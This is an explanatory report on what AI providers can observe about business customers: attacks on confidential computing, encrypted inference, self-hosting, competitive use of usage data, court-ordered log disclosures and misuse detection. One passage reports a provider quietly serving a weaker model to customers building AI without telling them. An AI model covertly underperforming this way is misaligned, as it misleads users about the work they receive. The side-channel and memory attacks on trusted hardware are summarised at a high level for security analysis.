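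An attacker who controls the server's ordinary software can sometimes learn far more. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a model running inside an Intel trusted execution environment. To save time, the system skipped the parts of the model that a given word didn't need. The attacker couldn't read the memory but could see which areas the model used. Different words use different parts, so the access pattern revealed the text. The reconstructed prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the attack slowed the model by only 3.7–7.2%.

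The attack requires a copy of the model's weights, which a provider normally has, and a service that skips parts of the model in this way. Jo and colleagues tested the attack on ordinary processors, whereas most large models run on GPUs. More generally, any efficiency measure that depends on the prompt can leak something about it.

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, describes a physical attack on confidential computing. The researchers attached equipment costing under $1,000 to the memory of a server whose operating system they controlled, and recovered keys that sign attestation reports. These keys would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the deception extended to Nvidia's confidential GPUs. Chip makers generally don't promise that their products will withstand physical attacks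 of this kind.

How well confidential computing protects a customer depends on whom the customer fears. It should work well against an honest-but-curious provider, which doesn't tamper with its own servers. A government that can order a provider to tamper with them is a more serious threat, as is a data centre employee.

Apple, Google and Meta try to limit the damage by preventing anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular machine. Suppose an attacker has compromised one server out of 1,000 and requests are assigned to servers at random, so each request has a 0.1% chance of reaching the compromised one. If the retailer sends 5,000 requests about Poland, about five will probably reach that server, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The attacker wouldn't know whose requests they were unless the text identified the retailer. A dedicated installation lacks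 this protection because the operator knows which machines belong to which customer.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Two cryptographic methods would remove the need to trust a chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result, which only the customer can decrypt. Secure multiparty computation splits the prompt into random-looking shares and gives one to each of several companies. The companies run the model together by exchanging messages, and they can read the prompt only if they pool their shares.

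Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation are far too slow for everyday use. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the slowdown at 100 to 10,000 times, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used homomorphic encryption to run BERT, a small language model from 2018, and took about ten minutes to process 128 tokens on one GPU. *PUMA* (Dong and colleagues, 2023) used multiparty computation and took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 200-token reply would take almost 17 hours.

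These methods could suit a small, valuable calculation, such as scoring one confidential record, but the provider would still know who sent the request, when, and roughly how large it was.

### Running an open-weight model oneself

If the retailer runs a downloaded model, its prompts stay on its own hardware. However, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. The gap matters little for translating a lease but could matter for a difficult programming task.

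The hardware is expensive, but a medium-sized company can now consider it. The 229-billion-parameter model in the Blackwell benchmark was MiniMax-M2.7, made by one of the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation. In the compressed form that Asad and Grunseid used, its weights take up roughly 130 gigabytes, so they fit on one of their GPUs, which has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. More GPUs let more employees use the model at once, though going from four to eight increased total output by only about 6% in their test. The retailer's GPUs would also sit idle at night, while a provider can use its own around the clock to serve many customers.

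If the retailer rented the hardware, it would still choose the model and control the software, but the cloud company could read the prompts in the machine's memory unless the retailer also used confidential computing. Services such as Tinfoil run open-weight models on confidential-computing hardware for customers who don't have the equipment or expertise to do it themselves.

The retailer would also become responsible for its own security. The vulnerable program at NEAR AI was SGLang, free software that anyone running a model might install. A provider with a full-time security team may fix such a flaw within hours, but a furniture company may not hear about it for weeks. For the Polish project, self-hosting is still the safest choice.

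### What each option still shows

Confidential computing hides a customer's text much better than the customer's identity. The provider can still see a business's account and billing records, as it can under zero data retention. Consumer systems can hide more because they don't charge for each request. In Google's system, for example, a separate server exchanges a device's credentials for an anonymous token, so the question is sent without the user's name.

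Agents are harder to protect in any of these arrangements. Forough and colleagues point out that securing the model doesn't automatically secure the tools, stored memories and outside services it uses. In *MosaicLeaks*, for example, web searches exposed fictional companies' research.

The table omits such tools and assumes that the hardware and software work as intended. The column on confidential business services is inferred from how accounts and billing work, because OpenAI's product is still in testing. Homomorphic encryption would leave much the same information visible to the provider.

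| What the provider can see | Ordinary business interface | Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Confidential service for businesses | Apple's, Google's and Meta's consumer systems | Model on the customer's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Yes, usually stored for up to 30 days | The model's servers process readable text; staff normally see only an alert's category and severity | No, apart from any safety alerts | No | No |
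| Identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not linked to the request; Meta can see who opened Incognito Chat | No |
| Timing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without a name attached | No |
| Volume | Yes | Yes | Yes, from billing and the size of encrypted messages | Total traffic, and perhaps how many tokens a device collects | No |
| Model choice | Yes | Yes | Yes, if prices differ by model | The company chooses the model | At most, a record of the download |
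| Feedback | Ratings, retries and follow-up messages | Ratings, and the number and timing of retries | Ratings the customer chooses to send, and the number and timing of later requests | Mostly group statistics | None |
| Payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No charge for each request | None, unless the licence requires a fee |

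## Strategic risks when the provider sees more than the customer

Even a provider that can't read a customer's text usually knows who the customer is, how much it uses the model and when that use changes. The customer knows much less about the provider, because it can't see who looks at the records of its usage or what they conclude. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this the "Reverse Information Paradox" in a July 2026 essay that PPC Land quotes. In the economist Kenneth Arrow's original paradox, buyers can't judge an idea until they have heard it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. In Nadella's version, the buyer reveals information to the seller by using what it bought.

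### Copying a customer's product

Many companies sell products that run on a provider's model. As a product gains users, its maker sends more requests, so the provider can track the product's growth through its billing records. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have warned that a provider could infer its customers' "scale and precise growth trajectories" this way. If usage of a start-up's lease-checking tool grows by 20% a month, it will be up by 73% after three months and nearly ninefold after a year. The provider could notice within the first three months and start building its own lease checker before the start-up has published any sales figures.

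The FTC staff added that providers may be breaking the ban on unfair methods of competition if they appropriate their customers' competitively significant information, but didn't report a case of this.

The providers' assurances only partly deal with this risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, OpenAI says it uses corporate customers' metadata only "to better understand how our services are used", and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises its data on how customers use its products. But a provider can choose a market to enter using only aggregate data. If thirty start-ups sell lease checkers, their combined growth is a better guide to demand than any one company's. If a single start-up accounts for 80% of the usage, the anonymised total roughly shows how its sales are changing.

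Amazon, the best-documented precedent, runs a marketplace where it also sells its own goods in competition with independent sellers. Automated systems fed with data make most of its retail decisions, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022). The Commission began investigating in 2019. A year later it took the preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in marketplace services in France and Germany, and that its use of sellers' non-public data to guide its own retail decisions prevented effective competition, according to Silicon Republic's *Amazon to be bound by EU competition law following lengthy negotiations* (2022).

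After Amazon promised to stop, the Commission closed the case without a sanction or a final finding that Amazon had broken the law. The promise on seller data binds the company for five years, according to the law firm Willkie (2022). Cuatrecasas' *The European Commission accepts Amazon's commitments and closes its investigation* describes it as covering non-public data "relating to, or derived from" the sellers' activities. An AI customer might want those words in its own contract because they would cover a provider's estimate of the customer's growth, whereas AI providers' terms mostly restrict the use of prompts and answers.

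The comparison with Amazon has limits. The EU's case depended on Amazon being dominant, and dominance would be harder to establish for an AI provider while several providers compete. Amazon could also stock a rival's bestseller fairly easily, but an AI provider has to build its own lease checker and persuade people to use it.

### Whether any AI provider has done this

AI providers compete with their customers, but nobody has publicly shown that a provider used a particular customer's usage data to build a competing product. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code overtook Cursor, an Anthropic customer, in revenue. Anthropic also invited the design companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners for Claude Design, then shortly before release added features that made it compete directly with their products. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's product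 chief left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive complained that Anthropic had been "not consistently candid".

If Anthropic learned anything useful about Figma, it could have done so without the usage logs. Partners discuss their products with each other, and a board member hears a company's plans directly.

The AI labs' loudest accusers, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, both sell software that would solve the problem they describe, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises that AI labs are quietly mining*. The Information considered the threat subtler than these rivals suggest, arising more from high-level usage data and chats that customers voluntarily share.

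The best argument against the accusation is that providers don't need private data to find a good market. Start-ups publicize their revenue, and an AI company's own programmers know that coding tools are useful. A provider would probably have launched a coding tool without studying its customers' accounts, so the launch is hardly evidence that it did study them. Still, the lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring. The Commission could demand Amazon's internal documents, but an AI customer can't see who has looked up its growth.

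### Knowing how much a customer depends on the model

Usage data can also help a provider in negotiations. Suppose the furniture retailer pays $20,000 a month for a model that answers customers' emails. An equally good rival charges the same, but switching would cost the retailer $120,000, mostly for rewriting and retesting its instructions to the model. Over a one-year contract, the retailer is better off staying unless the provider raises the price by more than $10,000 a month, or 50%.

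A provider that doesn't know what it would cost a retailer to switch has to guess how much to charge, and may lose the retailer by asking for too much. If it has seen that the retailer's instructions are long and specialised, and that the retailer's traffic never dips when a rival releases a new model, it can ask for a price much closer to the most the retailer would pay before switching. No public evidence shows a provider doing this, but a customer that received a high quote wouldn't know why.

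The evidence that providers can withdraw a model at short notice is better. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most access to Claude for Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had received less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. In The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. He also mentioned limited computing capacity.

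The takeover was in the news, so Anthropic didn't need Windsurf's logs to learn about it. But the logs would have shown how heavily Windsurf relied on Claude, and therefore how much cutting its access would hurt. It isn't known whether Anthropic considered this. Its stated reason is plausible, since few companies want to supply their largest competitor, but Anthropic was also selling Claude Code to the same programmers.

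A government, rather than the provider, may decide who can use a model. In June 2026, Anthropic cut access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The models came back after about two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A government that wanted to pressure a foreign ministry or company would find the provider's record of who depends on which model very useful.

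Large customers also have leverage. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes customers' objections to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some large customers, including Nvidia, restricted their employees' use of advanced models. Within months, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero retention while it prepared its system for storing monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. A furniture retailer complaining alone would probably not have changed the rule, but it benefits from the change if it qualifies.

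Customers can also leave. Nolan reports that open-weight models handle 29% of the traffic through Vercel's gateway, a service that distributes requests among models. That figure probably overstates how easily most companies could switch, because companies that use such a gateway have already prepared to switch.

### Who else can obtain the logs

A court can override a provider's promise to delete text. In 2025 the court in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order applied to ordinary API customers and to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

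OpenAI's general duty to preserve data ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep most of what it had already saved. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI also continues to save the output logs of accounts linked to almost 90 web domains that the news publishers selected, including those of India's *Deccan Herald* and the social network Parler. This requirement applies wherever the requests come from, and the stipulation doesn't require OpenAI to tell the account holders.

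OpenAI also had to hand over conversations. The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and the court settled on a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order because the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order adequately protected users. The sample excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs.

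Deleting prompts is a legal risk for the provider too. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs.

Storing data outside the United States gives a customer limited protection from US authorities. The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even on foreign servers, if the authorities have a valid warrant or order. US authorities might therefore be able to obtain a Polish ministry's prompts from a Frankfurt data centre if an American company controls them. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he couldn't guarantee French data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. EU law restricts such transfers, but its main data protection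 rules cover personal data, so they would protect the names in a ministry's prompts better than the details of its policy.

Courts haven't settled whether the CLOUD Act applies to chatbots. The act amended the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when certain companies may disclose their users' communications, and it applies to the same kinds of company. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT. If other courts go further and hold that it doesn't, users will lose that law's protection, and prosecutors may have to rely on other powers to obtain logs stored abroad.

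That ruling came in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people. The judge ordered the release of most of the killer's conversations on December 8, which OpenAI had argued to keep sealed (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in a separate privacy case, the company argued that a user had agreed to terms saying it may disclose prompts to third parties.

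Outsiders can also see a provider's logs without a court order. In Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users allege that outside contractors read conversations without consent, though no court has yet established this. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, exposing more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories. Later that year an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used, took the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's API customers, but no prompts.

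Email and cloud storage have exposed companies to all of this for decades, and a court can order the retailer to produce its own prompts. The retailer would know about that order and could contest it, but it may never find out if somebody demands the records from the provider.

### Acting on a wrong conclusion

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it quietly reduced the model's performance for customers who used it to build their own AI software or hardware. Its stated aim was to stop rival laboratories and foreign adversaries from using the model to improve their technology. After a public backlash, Anthropic agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model, The Decoder reports. Before that, a hospital training a small model to read X-rays could have received worse answers because its work resembled a rival AI laboratory's, and it couldn't have appealed because it wouldn't have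 known.

Filters aimed at dangerous subjects also affect many harmless customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that Fable 5's safeguards pass a conversation to an older model in under 5% of sessions. Suppose the true figure is 4% and one session in 1,000 is harmful. Even if the safeguards divert every harmful session, 97.5% of the diverted sessions are harmless. The policy may still be reasonable, because a slightly weaker answer is a minor inconvenience.

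The Windsurf case also involved a wrong prediction. OpenAI's deal to buy the company collapsed in July 2025, about a month after Anthropic cut Windsurf's access, and another coding company, Cognition, bought it instead. Anthropic had good reason to expect the takeover, which the press had reported widely. A prediction based only on usage patterns would usually have much less evidence behind it.

### Staging usage to mislead the provider

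A customer that knows the provider is watching its usage can change that usage to mislead the provider. For example, a retailer that uses the provider's model to answer emails might send 30% of them to a rival for a month before its contract comes up for renewal, so that the provider thinks it is about to leave and offers a discount. This costs little, because the rival's model answers the emails too. The retailer may not have decided whether it is bluffing or genuinely trying out the rival, and the provider can't easily tell which it is.

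A longer deception, such as pretending to expand into Spain instead of Poland, would be as hard to keep up as the decoy projects described earlier. An experienced provider would also give little weight to signals that are easy to fake.

There are few public examples of customers using false activity to mislead a provider about their plans. Distillation campaigns used fake accounts to look like ordinary customers, but more to hide their usage than to invent a false purpose. OpenAI accuses the *Times* of manipulating prompts to force ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. The newspaper's lawyers have described this as a search for evidence of copying, so they were trying to persuade a court, not mislead OpenAI. Still, an analyst who found those prompts in the logs without knowing who wrote them might conclude that readers often use ChatGPT to get around the paywall.

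### What it costs to blind the provider

Providers have found spam networks, distillation campaigns and a Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister through the same view of usage that exposes a retailer's plans.

The Tumbler Ridge case is the strongest argument for letting a provider see what its customers do, but it also shows how little that can achieve. OpenAI banned the killer's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but didn't tell the police, and she opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them. The company has since promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban and to set up a procedure for referring threats to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Anonymous access would make the first promise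 very hard to keep, and if conversations were encrypted so that OpenAI couldn't read them, it would have little to refer to the police.

The Stack reported in 2025 that OpenAI was already having a small team of people review the conversations of users who seemed to be planning violence. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a service has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others. That makes about 10,000 false alarms, so under 1% of flags are correct. If reviewers who read the conversations dismiss 99% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, about 190 reports remain, and nearly half are correct. Without the text, reviewers couldn't narrow the list this way, so the provider would have to give the police all of the roughly 10,000 names or none of them.

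This argument is much weaker for a verified business asking about leases. A provider could reasonably see less of a customer's text when it has good evidence of the customer's identity and kind of work. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its temporary offer of zero retention for the Fable models, which covers eligible organisations' internal business applications. A product open to the public has users whom neither company has checked.

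### Comparing the compromises

No single arrangement deals with every risk, partly because text and billing data need different protection.

| Compromise | Competition and leverage | Access by others | Detecting misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks inside protected hardware | Hides the text, but bills still show growth and dependence | Strong protection for text | Good for known kinds of misuse |
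| Narrow reporting of alerts | Same as above if staff can't read the text | Alerts and account records remain within reach | Weaker, because nobody can check the context |
| Independent audits | Could deter staff from misusing billing data | No protection from a valid court order | No loss |
| Splitting work among providers | Reduces dependence and what each provider sees | Less text in each place, but more places | Worse, because attackers can split their work too |

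Automated checks inside protected hardware are the best compromise for customers who mainly fear that someone will read their text. Attestation could let them confirm which checks are running. But engineers couldn't study the classifier's mistakes, so they would have to improve it using invented examples or real ones that customers agreed to share.

Even when reporting is narrow, it matters who gets the alert. In Anthropic's design the customer gets it, which works well if one of the customer's employees is misusing the model. If the customer is the culprit, it learns from the alert that its method has been noticed. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic's description of the design as giving "complete privacy". That is too strong, because Anthropic would still know who the customer is and how much it uses the model.

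Audits suit the competition risk better, because the provider needs billing data but can restrict who looks at it. The Amazon settlement provided for an independent trustee to monitor whether the company kept its promises. An AI provider could record every time an employee looks up one customer's usage and let an auditor check a random sample. If 5% of the look-ups had no proper reason, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The auditor would miss unrecorded look-ups and couldn't stop a product manager from remembering a growth chart shown in a sales meeting.

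Splitting the work is the only one of these measures that customers can take without the provider's agreement. In the earlier takeover example, three independent signals together raised the probability of a planned takeover from 1% to 38%. If three providers each see only one signal and don't share information, no provider's estimate goes above 5%. The retailer gets this benefit only if it splits the takeover research among the providers. If it gave one provider all the legal and financial work and another all the programming, the first would still see the whole plan.

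Splitting requests between cloud companies may not help if both sell the same model. Like Google, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, requires customers to agree to share retained data with the model's maker before they can use certain models. A gateway run by another company doesn't solve the problem either, since that company may see all the requests the retailer has split.
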